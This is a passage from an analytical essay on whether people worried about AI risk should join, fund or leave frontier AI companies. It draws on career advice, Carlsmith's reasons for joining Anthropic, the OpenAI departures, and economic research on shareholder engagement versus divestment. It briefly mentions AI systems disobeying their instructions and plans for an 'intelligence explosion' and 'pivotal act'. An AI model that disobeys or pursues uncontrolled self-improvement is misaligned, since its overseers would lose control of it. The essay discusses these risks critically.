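### Who is replaceable, and who makes a truce harder

The reply that someone else would fill the job is strongest for an ordinary engineer who would leave quietly for another one, since no minister or journalist would hear about the departure. It is also fairly strong for an alignment researcher whose successor would care less about safety. Even CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

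Founders and large funders are harder to replace, and a new company can also hinder a joint slowdown. If each frontier company would agree to one with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, three companies would all agree about 51 percent of the time, and four about 41 percent. The independence is unrealistic, because companies watch each other, and a careful newcomer might persuade the rest to agree. Alexander's fallback plan depends on similar cooperation, since the most careful companies would have to pause together. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he accepts some risk that they will fail to arrange this.

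In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that a plan of this kind can stay in the hands of careful people. He compares it with the openly nationalist case for American dominance in AI and finds that both rest on the same argument, that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we must get there first. Any side can reason this way, and each side's speed then confirms the others' fears. Karnofsky's answer to such appeals was that the people who would carry on are not like him. But they can use his argument without sharing his values if they trust themselves more than their rivals, as Altman did in 2015 when he wanted anyone but Google to build AI first.

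The reply also assumes that whoever stops leaves the race permanently. Irving proposes a trial pause, so he thinks Alexander attacked a straw man. He adds that the more modest-sounding request, a promise to stop if the others do, may be harder for a company to keep, because it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were going to do. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, after the summer's incidents, and resumed under tighter controls. It stayed in the race, but two weeks is too short to tell whether its rivals would have joined a longer pause or used it to overtake OpenAI.

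## The case for taking part only on conditions

Someone who fears AI can take one job at a frontier company and turn down another, or accept a job after deciding what would make her leave. A company can also set itself conditions, such as staying close to the frontier without moving it forward. People who defend taking part on conditions often accept much of the case against the race, but they think whether joining gives real influence depends on the job and its terms.

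### Which jobs to take

The fullest career advice on the subject is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours last revised substantially in August 2024. It answers "it's complicated", but favours jobs aimed directly at the dangers, such as alignment research, writing the rules for releasing new systems, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and human resources, because they mainly make the company more successful and so bring powerful AI sooner. The exception is people who trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. Security work probably helps however irresponsible the company is, but public relations work does not.

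80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. Her extra ability would add to the harm or protection the job produces, which is a reason to turn down harmful jobs and accept protective ones.

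Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, starts from the opposite assumption and gives similar advice. He thinks that if a worried person refuses an alignment job, an equally good engineer who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. He is answering critics who say that today's alignment methods probably won't work on superintelligence, so they speed up the companies without making anyone safer. They add that the methods reduce the chance of a small, frightening accident that might have led people to pause. Defenders reply that the methods could at least make it safe to use AI a generation or two more advanced, which could then help with alignment research. Halberstadt thinks this dispute should guide independent researchers but is no reason to refuse a company job. That follows only if the replacement would be just as good. If the critics are right and the worried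 candidate is the better engineer, she does more damage than her replacement would.

Some people take a job they consider slightly harmful to learn skills they can later use for safety. One anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours estimated the harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so the adviser reasoned that one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field, while the same person might go on to lead a neglected area of safety. The adviser conceded that this reasoning doesn't apply to large labs or funders. The estimate also assumes that a researcher at a frontier company is an average conference author, which is probably false. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical work.

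Advice based on job titles can go out of date. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours judged that post-training, the work done on a model after its main training, was less likely to speed up the field than building larger models. Within weeks OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that got much of its ability from reinforcement learning during post-training. Someone who had chosen post-training as the more cautious option would then have been working on one of the main sources of progress.

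80,000 Hours advises that wanting to change a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to work there, though it can be a bonus. The best jobs on its list are worth doing even if management never listens. The organisation has some connection to the companies it assesses through Karnofsky, who, as it discloses, co-founded its largest funder.

### Carlsmith's reasons and terms

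Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent nearly seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character and written principles of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future. He thought Anthropic might play an important role in such a disaster and that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence. He wrote that in a wiser world, no company would be allowed to build it yet.

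He went mainly because he thought this particular job suited him unusually well. He also wanted to see first-hand the companies he had been writing about. He acknowledged the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions help little. He answered that an obedient system can still cause a catastrophe if its instructions are flawed, and that the content of the instructions may affect how well developers can train a model to follow them. The instructions also matter for other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power.

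Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without it, but warns that this exercise can mislead, because one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He doesn't think his decision depends on the company's overall effect, however. He writes that an employee should expect to strengthen whatever her employer is already doing, but that her own work can sometimes outweigh that effect. He believes this is true of some people he knows at companies he considers worse than Anthropic.

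He is also wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost, so his reasons for joining would hold even if the company did not make a real sacrifice for safety.

His terms mostly protect his independence. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see his Anthropic shares lose value.

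A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was taking shares at all. The commenter argued that someone whose work might lead him to conclude that further training is unsafe should make sure he would not lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith admits that the risk of distorted incentives remains. Refusing the shares would have been a stronger safeguard than planning to be comfortable without them.

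His terms are much less detailed about Anthropic's conduct. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would. But he named no event that would show the time had come, and one reader asked him what the conditions for dropping out might be. If he leaves Anthropic, he expects the most likely reason will be better work elsewhere.

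### Near the frontier but not ahead of it

Anthropic initially aimed to stay near the front of the field without leading it, which was something like a condition on its own participation. Holding back the first Claude fit that aim, because researchers still had a strong model to study and rivals had no new release to respond to.

Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, describes how the company's position on capabilities work changed. At first it was unsure whether to do this work at all. Then it aimed to be near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

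The middle position would have been hard to hold even for a company that sincerely meant to. To stay a fixed distance behind the leaders, a company has to improve as fast as they do, so its costs rise with theirs while it sells a weaker product. A six-month lag is also a larger gap in capability when six months separates two generations of models than when models improve slowly.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise is less clear. Carlsmith notes some evidence that early investors thought it had committed itself not to push the frontier. If it did, he thinks breaking that commitment is a reason to expect less of its other safety promises. But Anthropic had made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggests to him that its reluctance was genuine. He argues that benefiting from a genuine reluctance and later abandoning it is different from breaking a promise. That is a fair defence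 of the founders' honesty, but it is not much help to an investor or recruit who relied on the reluctance and needed to know how much competition would make Anthropic abandon it.

### What the OpenAI departures changed

In the spring of 2024, several senior safety staff left OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, and left the company. According to 80,000 Hours, they cited a lack of support, particularly because the team had reportedly not received the 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly promised it. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May. He said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and he joined Anthropic the same month.

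OpenAI then dissolved the team. The departures brought no visible change on the issue that had prompted them. This outcome also fits poorly with Amodei's account of competition for staff, since OpenAI had lost a scarce researcher to Anthropic and knew why.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure had a clearer result. He was a policy researcher at OpenAI who left in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company), though he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign by threatening to take their equity, and the agreements barred them from acknowledging that the agreements existed. Journalists exposed the terms in May, and 80,000 Hours attributes the end of the practice to the public outcry. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith calls that bad, and notes that the company has stopped using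 them and no longer enforces the old ones.

This was a real change, and it probably would not have come so soon if everyone had signed. OpenAI lost some control over its critics, but it did not have to give up computing power or delay a model. Leaving won the demand that was easy for OpenAI to meet but not the harder one, as Hirschman's logic would predict.

The demand was worth winning even though it was easy to grant. If a former employee cannot explain publicly why she left, the company loses only her labour, so her threat to resign carries less weight. When Coxon resigned, he could criticise OpenAI as well as Anthropic while still holding OpenAI shares. Under the old terms, he might have had to choose between keeping those shares and criticising OpenAI.

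Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project and co-write *AI 2027*, a widely read report on how the race might go. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites him as an example of the influence former employees can have. It also credits current OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained "meaningful clarifications and commitments". Those employees got a response without resigning, though the earlier departures may have made management take them more seriously. Outsiders cannot tell how much the departures contributed, and the commitments may not change the company's decisions.

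The departures also changed the advice given to people thinking of joining. When 80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler (2024) announced the revised version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, they wrote that the past year's events had made them more concerned about these jobs, though they still thought some people should take them.

### Conditions that their author can rewrite

A company that sets its own conditions can also remove them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to halt. Sometimes it will have good reason, since a rule written in 2023 for the systems of 2026 is likely to be wrong in places. But when the company that benefits from a change also decides whether it was justified, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is fixing the rule or weakening it. Carlsmith draws a similar lesson from earlier complaints about Anthropic's safety policy. He thinks the ease of revision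 shows the limits of voluntary rules, even when a company follows its own amendment procedure.

Zarkesh credits Anthropic with recently delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. These steps required sacrifice, but the company took them voluntarily and is free to reverse them.

The same weakness affects the plan to race ahead and then pause, which CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour. In this account, the company pauses when it reaches the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then completes an "intelligence explosion" of rapid recursive self-improvement and gambles on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that makes the world safe. The pause is a condition, but it depends on Anthropic's own estimate of what it can control, made when it would have the most to lose by stopping. CA23 closes by recommending ways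 for both the company and individual employees to improve Anthropic's effect on the world. The company can change the point at which it stops, and an employee who can't persuade it to do so can still stop working for it.

Conditions are harder to bend when somebody else checks them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator can tell the public that a company has broken a condition it set for itself, but only a regulator, a court or enough of the company's own staff can make it stop.

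### Departures that people keep postponing

An employee's private conditions have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose she would lose 10 units by leaving, counting money, colleagues and influence, and each compromise her employer makes does 1 unit of harm that she could avoid by leaving. If she judges each compromise separately, she will never find one worth resigning over. After twenty of them, she has accepted 20 units of harm to avoid losing 10. She could have avoided this by estimating at the start how many compromises to expect, or by setting a limit on the total.

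Leaving also tends to get harder over time. 80,000 Hours says some people don't leave when they think they should because the pay is so high and so heavily weighted towards those who stay, a problem it calls "golden handcuffs". It recommends keeping savings and friends outside the company. Jobs can also change, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied to work on catastrophic risks.

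Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, doubts that people in this position can judge it well. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalls telling himself for years that the catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time, because he needed to believe this to keep doing work he loved. Zarkesh did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left Anthropic. Part of the case for working there is that rivals can't be trusted, so an employee who thinks better of them finds her own work harder to justify. She would therefore struggle to keep a resolution to leave once the other companies become as careful as Anthropic, because she has a reason not to notice when they do.

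Halberstadt proposes that people publicly set explicit red lines before they join, and that they try to coordinate with colleagues if they resign. A public line is more embarrassing to abandon, and a group is harder to replace than one person. A red line works best when others can see whether the company has crossed it, as with "I will leave if the company releases a model its outside evaluators call unsafe." A pledge to leave "if the company stops being responsible" leaves the employee to decide what that means later, when she has more to lose.

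Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before he joined, so readers can at least see whether they change. He declined to rule out learning things that would bring him closer to his new colleagues' opinions, which is reasonable, since they may know things he doesn't. But if his views do move towards theirs, he and his readers will find it hard to tell how much of the change came from what he learned and how much from the job's effect on him.

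## What investors achieve by engaging and by selling

Shareholders' choices are easier to study than employees' decisions to stay or leave, which produce few comparable records, because funds disclose what they own and how they vote. Economists have used these disclosures to compare engagement, in which shareholders write letters, hold meetings and vote, with divestment, in which they sell the shares or refuse to hold them. Most of this research concerns pollution and other social harms. A fund that dislikes an oil company can own shares and argue for change or avoid the company, much as a researcher who fears AI can join an AI company or stay out. The comparison is limited because a fund that buys existing shares does not help produce oil, whereas a researcher who joins an AI company may help build AI.

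### How a little concern can win a vote

The central theory comes from *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022), which concludes that engaging works better than selling when most shareholders care at least slightly about other people, and that selling works better when most don't care at all.

Suppose each company does $30 million of harm, spread over people worldwide, and could prevent it by spending $10 million. A hundred investors each own 1 percent of every company. Let *λ* be the dollar value an investor puts on a dollar gained by a stranger. It is 0 for someone entirely selfish and 1 for someone who cares about strangers as much as herself.

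The shareholders of one company vote on whether it should clean up. If it does, each of them loses $100,000. For any one investor, the effect on everybody else is $30 million of harm prevented, minus the $9.9 million that the other shareholders lose, which leaves $20.1 million. She votes yes if *λ* × $20.1 million is more than $100,000, and that is true once *λ* passes about 0.005. In other words, she only has to value a stranger's dollar at half a cent. If *s* is her share of the company, *d* the cost of cleaning up and *h* the harm, she votes yes when

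*λ* × [*h* − (1 − *s*) × *d*] > *s* × *d*.

A sole owner would have to pay the whole $10 million to prevent the $30 million of harm, so she cleans up only if she values a stranger's dollar at more than 33 cents. One of a hundred equal shareholders needn't be more altruistic than the sole owner to vote for the cleanup, because she pays only one hundredth of the cost and her vote, if decisive, makes the other ninety-nine pay the rest. Broccardo and colleagues compare this to a tax, which overcomes people's reluctance to pay for a public good alone.

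They apply the same reasoning to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic waste instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented $350 million in harm, but DuPont chose not to. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of the company, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. Someone with $500,000 spread across the American stock market today would own so little of such a company that her share of the cost would be 19 cents. They stress that the calculation for the Bronfmans is hypothetical and that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.

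This result assumes an idealised vote: the vote is binding, everyone knows the cost and the harm, and each shareholder votes as though her vote will decide the matter. Somebody also has to pay to put the proposal on the ballot. If shareholders count the harm but ignore the cost to one another, they will vote for clean-ups that cost more than they are worth.

### Why selling does less

If the investors who care sell their shares and hold only companies that have cleaned up, the buyers will be people who mind the harm less. A small discount is enough to attract them, because the polluting company is as profitable as before. That discount is the only pressure on its managers to clean up. In the example, when a fifth of investors sell, the price of a polluting company falls by at most $2 million, while cleaning up would cost $10 million.

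Some companies may clean up anyway, because they can then sell their shares to the investors who left. If *μ* is the fraction of investors who sell, the model's formula for the fraction of companies that clean up can be written as

*f* = *μ* − *k* × *μ* × (1 − *μ*),

or zero if that comes out negative. The number *k* is larger when cleaning up is expensive and when other investors readily take the unwanted shares.

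| Investors who sell | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% clean up | 4% | 0% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |
| 80% | 72% | 64% | 48% |

If other investors buy the shares readily enough, half the market can sell without changing any company. Selling also requires each investor to care much more about other people than voting does, because the clean companies she holds earn less but their shares cost the same. If a clean-up costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm, Broccardo and colleagues' results imply that an investor must value a stranger's dollar at 25 cents or more to divest, but only at half a cent to vote for the clean-up.

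The comparison reverses when most investors are selfish, and selling then achieves more than voting. If 60 of the hundred have a *λ* of zero, they each lose $100,000 when a company cleans up and see no benefit, so they vote no. The other 40 lose every vote however much they care. If those 40 sell instead, 28 percent of companies clean up when *k* is 0.5. That requires the 40 to value a stranger's dollar at about 35 cents or more. If they value it at between 35 and 50 cents, each will sell only if enough of the others do, so one large fund's announcement might lead the rest to sell.

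A takeover can also undo a shareholder vote. Suppose a company is worth $100 million while it pollutes and $90 million after its shareholders vote to stop. A bidder who doesn't care about pollution can offer $95 million and reverse the decision. Each small shareholder accepts, even if she voted for the clean-up, because her own refusal would not stop the sale. American companies now have legal defences against bids their shareholders oppose, which makes such takeovers less likely.

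The authors say the biggest limitation of their analysis is that it treats people's concern as fixed. A divestment campaign makes news each time a well-known institution joins it, while a corporate vote makes news twice at most. Selling may therefore be the better way to get more people to care.

### Supplying new money on conditions

Investors in these examples trade shares that already exist. In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) consider an investor who gives a company new money on condition that it produces cleanly. They assume that profit-seeking investors will fund anything profitable, so in their model withholding money achieves nothing.

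A small example illustrates the model. A business owner can raise enough from ordinary investors to build either ten dirty plants, each adding $3 million in value, or five clean ones, each adding $1 million. She can build fewer clean plants because lower profits support less borrowing. If she cares only about money, she builds the dirty plants and makes $30 million. A socially responsible fund wants her to build ten clean plants instead. Those would add only $10 million in value, and she will refuse any deal that leaves her with less than $30 million, so the fund has to lose $20 million. If each dirty plant does $4 million of harm and a clean one does none, the fund pays $20 million to prevent $40 million of harm.

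Whether a fund will give up profit to reduce pollution depends on how it counts harm. Under what Oehmke and Opp call a narrow mandate, it counts only the pollution of companies it owns. It can then get a perfect score by buying companies that were already clean, which sacrifices no profit and changes nothing. Under an impact mandate, it compares pollution with what would have happened without its money. It will then accept a loss, and its best investment may be a heavily polluting company that it can make cleaner. In Oehmke and Opp's model, a fund that gives up no profit has no effect.

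The fund also has to put its condition into the contract. It can buy a bond whose terms specify the technology, or buy voting shares while other investors hold non-voting ones. Musk's donations to OpenAI were also new money, but they gave him neither such a bond nor voting shares.

### How much selling raises the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated how much divestment costs the companies it targets. When enough investors sell, the share price falls and the company must offer higher returns to raise money, so fewer of its projects are worth doing. Their formula for the size of this effect has three inputs: socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth, they avoid about a quarter of companies, and the shares they avoid rise and fall very closely with the shares they keep. Because the two groups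 of shares are so similar, other investors need hardly any inducement to swap one for the other.

The resulting rise in the cost of capital is 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $44,000 a year on a billion dollars of capital. Socially responsible investors would need to make up more than 80 percent of the market for the effect to matter. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that entering or leaving the index behind the world's largest social index fund had little effect on companies' share prices. Earlier researchers found the same for divestment from apartheid South Africa.

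However, *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2022) cites a study of what managers told investors in quarterly calls. By that measure, managers of heavily polluting companies thought their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to clean companies between 2016 and 2021, almost 600 times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure. The two numbers measure different things, and a manager who expects stricter climate laws could report a higher cost of capital even if no fund had sold a share. Still, managers' beliefs about their cost of capital can change what their companies build, even if those beliefs are wrong.

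Hartzmark and Shue think that selling might be worse if it succeeds in raising polluters' cost of capital than if it fails. Cleaner equipment costs money now and pays back later, so a company short of cash tends to keep running the old plant. In their data, the average heavy polluter emits 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as the average clean company, so nearly all the room for improvement is at the polluters. They compare Travelers, an insurer that emitted about 33,000 tons of carbon in 2021, with Martin Marietta, a building materials maker that emitted 5.1 million. Martin Marietta had spent money on cleaner methods and cut its emissions per ton of cement from 0.84 to 0.77 in three years. If more expensive capital made it give up that progress, its emissions would rise by about a million tons, or thirty times what Travelers emits.

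To test whether this happens in general, Hartzmark and Shue looked at companies whose industry had a bad year. They left out each company's own results so that its choices could not have caused the slump. Heavy polluters became dirtier after such years, especially those with large debts, while clean companies hardly changed. Most of these shocks had nothing to do with ethical investors, so the researchers have to assume that companies respond the same way to any rise in financing costs. In a 2026 version, they say more cautiously that such strategies "contain a counterproductive channel". They also accept that making capital expensive enough would drive polluters out of business, which suits an investor who wants the industry to shrink.

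Small investors expect green investments to do much more for the climate than experts do. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked the public and academic experts how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 green investment would offset. The median answer was 10 percent among private investors and 2 percent among experts, whose most common answer was zero. Kölbel, Ramelli and colleagues (2026), in *Green Investing and Political Behavior*, found no sign that people who believe their investments already help lose interest in laws that would help more. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, they offered some people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, and those people supported the law as much as people who did not get the offer.

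### What engagement wins

A large asset manager gave Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li its records of 2,152 private attempts to change 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. Their paper, *Active Ownership* (2015), reports that 18 percent succeeded. The rate was 24 percent for requests about corporate governance and 13 percent for environmental and social ones. Successful attempts took an average of two or three rounds of contact and about a year and a half.

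After allowing for company size, the share prices of companies that agreed to investors' requests rose by 7.1 percent over the following year, while those of companies that refused showed no reaction. Karakaş takes this as evidence that engagement improves companies. The rise also suggests that many of the changes cost the companies little, so they would fail the third test of influence, which is whether the organisation gave something up.

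The records also don't establish whether engagement caused the changes that investors count as successes. An asset manager that talks regularly to executives can learn what they already plan to do, ask for it, and record a success. Mirova, an asset manager, summarises a later study in which a single letter, call or meeting succeeded about 1 percent of the time and repeated contact nearly 45 percent. Repeated contact may persuade companies, but investors may also keep talking mainly to those that seem likely to agree.

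*The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) reports an experiment that removed the doubt by choosing companies at random. Heeb and Kölbel worked with a firm that compiles stock indices, which funds use as lists of what to buy. Under the published rules of the firm's climate indices, a company without a verified climate target loses weight every year and drops out in 2030. In February 2022, the firm's chief executive wrote to the chairpersons of 300 companies, drawn at random from 1,227 that had no target. The letter explained the rule and asked each company to commit to a target. Heeb and Kölbel then checked for commitments in a public register that the index firm did not control.

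After a year, 63 of the 300 companies that got a letter (21.0 percent) had made a commitment or set a target, compared with 146 of the 927 that got no letter (15.7 percent). So the letters produced about 16 commitments or targets that would not otherwise have existed, though the range of uncertainty is wide. An asset manager would probably have recorded all 63 as successes.

The rule applied to both groups, so the experiment measured the effect of telling companies about a threat that already existed. Little money was visibly behind that threat. Funds directly tracking the firm's climate indices held about $100 million, or roughly $50,000 for each company in them, although far larger institutions also had licences to use the indices. In Hirschman's terms, the letter made leaders think they were more likely to lose investors, while the actual loss stayed small. The request was also specific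 and affordable, and the authors warn against assuming that other kinds would work as well. They left out 63 companies that a larger investor campaign was already pressing, so the result doesn't apply to the biggest emitters.

The effect seems to have lasted. In a newer summary, *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, Kölbel and Heeb (2024) report a 6.4 percentage point difference in the share of companies with targets within two years, and a fall in reported emissions of about 18 percent after four. That fall is large for one letter that changed whether about one company in sixteen had a target. Either the letter also influenced companies whose target status stayed the same, or the estimate is too high.

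### Selling and voting at the same time

Luigi Zingales argued on a panel reported by ProMarket that exit and voice tend to undermine each other. Each concerned investor who sells leaves one fewer to vote at the next meeting, and an investor who wants votes has to hold the shares that others are trying to make unpopular. But in Heeb and Kölbel's study, the index firm's letter combined the two and worked. The difference is timing, because the firm said it would leave unless the company acted, whereas an investor who has already sold has no vote and no further threat to make.

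Many funds sell too early by this standard. Fatima Zahra Filali-Adib, Daniel Schmidt and Bastian von Beschwitz studied how mutual funds reacted to 3,213 corporate scandals. According to Mirova's *Voice and Exit*, funds that had been through more scandals became more likely to vote for environmental and social proposals, and also more likely to sell risky companies, even when selling meant losing votes. Their customers had been withdrawing money after scandals. Such a fund may be protecting its business more than trying to change anyone's conduct.

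Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice?*, asked which kind of shareholder companies respond to. He sorted nearly 2,000 American funds by whether they favoured companies with good social records and whether they voted against management on social questions. He then looked at times when customer withdrawals forced funds to sell shares in everything they held, for reasons unrelated to any one company. When funds that voted against management on social questions had to sell 1 percent of a company's shares, the chance of a new scandal at that company over the next year rose by almost 30 percent, from a low base. Forced sales by funds that only favoured companies with good social records had no such effect on average.

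The personal interests of directors and chief executives explain much of the pattern. Companies responded more to voting funds in years when more directors were up for re-election. The threat of selling had an effect, though a weaker one than voting, where the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price. Saint-Jean measured misconduct such as fraud and discrimination, which a company can reduce without giving up its main business.

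### ExxonMobil and the Church of England

In December 2020 a new investment firm, Engine No. 1, began a campaign against the board of ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company. The firm owned 0.02 percent of the shares. The following May, shareholders elected three of the firm's four candidates, according to CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board*. *The Revolution That Wasn’t*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the stake cost $35 million and that the board had twelve members.

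Engine No. 1, a tiny shareholder, had won a majority, as is possible in Broccardo and colleagues' theory, but the voters may not have been voting out of concern for the climate. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon had performed badly and had no plan for making money as the world used less oil. David Swift, Engine No. 1's chief operating officer, told the ProMarket panel that the firm made economic arguments to avoid "an ideological battle". BlackRock and State Street, two of the world's largest asset managers, could support it without agreeing to lose any money.

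Exxon made some concessions before the vote. It announced a low-carbon business and stronger plans to cut its own emissions, according to Inside Climate News' *Q&A* with Charlie Penner, who ran the campaign. By the end of 2021 it had brought its emissions targets forward, but S&P Global's *Rapping ExxonMobil net-zero efforts, activist investor hopes new board members spark change* (2021) reported that it still had no net-zero pledge. It later promised net-zero emissions by 2030 from the shale operations it runs in the Permian Basin, a large oil region in Texas and New Mexico. Andrew Logan of Ceres, an environmental investor network, told Sustainable Investor that the new board had made a material difference. He said that for twenty years Exxon had refused to set even a simple target or let investors meet its directors.

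The promise for the Permian covers emissions from producing the oil, but most of the carbon comes from burning it. Climate activists mostly thought nothing meaningful had changed, according to *Exxon and Engine No. 1* (2023), a post on the DealLawyers.com Blog. Exxon went on to expand, and in December 2025 it forecast that its Permian output would reach 2.5 million barrels a day by 2030, double the 2024 level and above its previous forecast, according to Permian Basin Oil and Gas Magazine's *ExxonMobil forecasts double production in Permian by 2030 from 2024* (2025). This month it set a target of 5 million barrels a day from all its fields in 2027, up from 4.5 million this year, according to EconoTimes' *ExxonMobil Targets 5 Million Barrels of Oil Equivalent a Day in 2027* (2026). Some of the growth since the vote came from buying Pioneer, a rival in the Permian, which only transferred existing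 production to Exxon.

So the campaign changed disclosure, targets and some appointments but did not reduce output. Engine No. 1 may not have caused all of these changes. Good (2021), in *Activist Wins Two Exxon Board Seats*, wrote the day after the vote that Exxon had already moved towards several of the demands, and he expected no wholesale change of strategy.

The Church of England tried engagement first and then sold. In 2018 its governing assembly told the bodies that invest its endowment and pensions to keep pressing fossil fuel companies and, by 2023, to sell any that were not on course to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The Church's Pensions Board helped lead investors' talks with Shell, which agreed in December 2018 to set short-term emissions targets and link executives' pay to them.

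In June 2023 Shell said that it would keep its oil output steady until 2030. Days later both church bodies announced that they would sell their remaining holdings in the big oil companies, because none had adequate plans. The endowment's list included Shell, BP and ExxonMobil, where Engine No. 1's directors had served for two years. Shell later weakened its 2030 target for carbon intensity and dropped its 2035 target, and BP decided to spend more on oil and gas. The sale probably caused none of this, because the church's holdings were far too small to affect the companies. The Pensions Board turned its attention to companies that use oil, such as car makers.

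The church had followed the theory of exit and voice by making a clear demand, setting a deadline and keeping its word. But meeting the demand would have required the companies to give up part of their main business, and losing one shareholder did them almost no harm. In both cases investors obtained targets, reports and access, but did not get a company to produce less oil. Selling at least freed the church's staff for other work, and its verdict carried some weight because it had spent years trying to change the companies. Engine No. 1's campaign left three directors on the board, who could still influence decisions that outsiders never see.

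### What carries over to AI

Buying a share on the stock market gives money to the previous owner, not to the company. If the company later ignores the buyer, she has wasted her time but hasn't made its product arrive sooner. Founding a laboratory immediately adds researchers, computing power and another competitor, whether or not the founders influence anyone. A shareholder who fails to influence a company therefore does almost no harm, while a founder who fails may do a lot. Evidence that engagement works better than divestment can't justify joining the race, because the investors in these studies didn't have to start a new oil company to gain influence.

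When a private AI company sells new shares, the money pays for chips and staff, so the buyer adds capacity much as a founder does. When an employee sells existing shares to an outside investor, the company gets nothing. Once a company of Anthropic's size lists on the stock market, anyone will be able to buy existing shares easily. A safety-minded fund could then buy votes without paying for chips, unless it bought newly issued shares.

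Oehmke and Opp offer a better argument for funding a new laboratory, but its condition is hard to meet. Their fund does good because the owner builds ten clean plants instead of ten dirty ones. Funding a careful AI company works this way if its founders would otherwise have built a careless one, or if its success takes money, staff and customers from careless rivals. If the rivals stay the same size, the careful company operates alongside them without replacing any of their work. And if any promising AI company can raise the money anyway, a backer who accepts no financial sacrifice has probably not changed how carefully the company works.

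Careful founders are also weakest when they enter. Broccardo and colleagues show that when many selfish entrepreneurs compete for funds, one who means to put social goals ahead of profit can't raise enough to start, because investors value her company at less than it costs to set up. She has more freedom later, once the start-up costs are paid and the company earns more than it needs. This supports Decker's view that caution requires market power. So a founder may have to promise investors ordinary profits at first and hope to be careful afterwards.

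The case for voice depends on winning a majority of votes. Engine No. 1 could win because Exxon's shares were widely held and each carried one vote. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the two founders hold shares with extra votes and control about half the total, so nearly every other shareholder could favor safety and still lose the vote. The people with the most say inside AI companies are also often those who would lose the most money from restraint. The small shareholder in the first example needed to value a stranger's dollar at only half a cent because caution cost her so little. A founder or early employee with a fortune in one AI company is closer to the sole owner, who needed to value it at 33 cents.

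Winning the vote would bind only that company. In the pollution model, a company that cleans up removes its own $30 million of harm, whatever its competitors do. In an AI race, however, rivals may soon build what one company declines to build. If they would cause 80 percent of the harm anyway, the $10 million clean-up prevents only $6 million of harm, and even a shareholder who cares about strangers as much as herself should vote no. With these numbers, restraint is worth voting for only if rivals would replace less than two thirds of the harm. A measure that makes the company's own models safer is more likely to meet that condition than a delay is.

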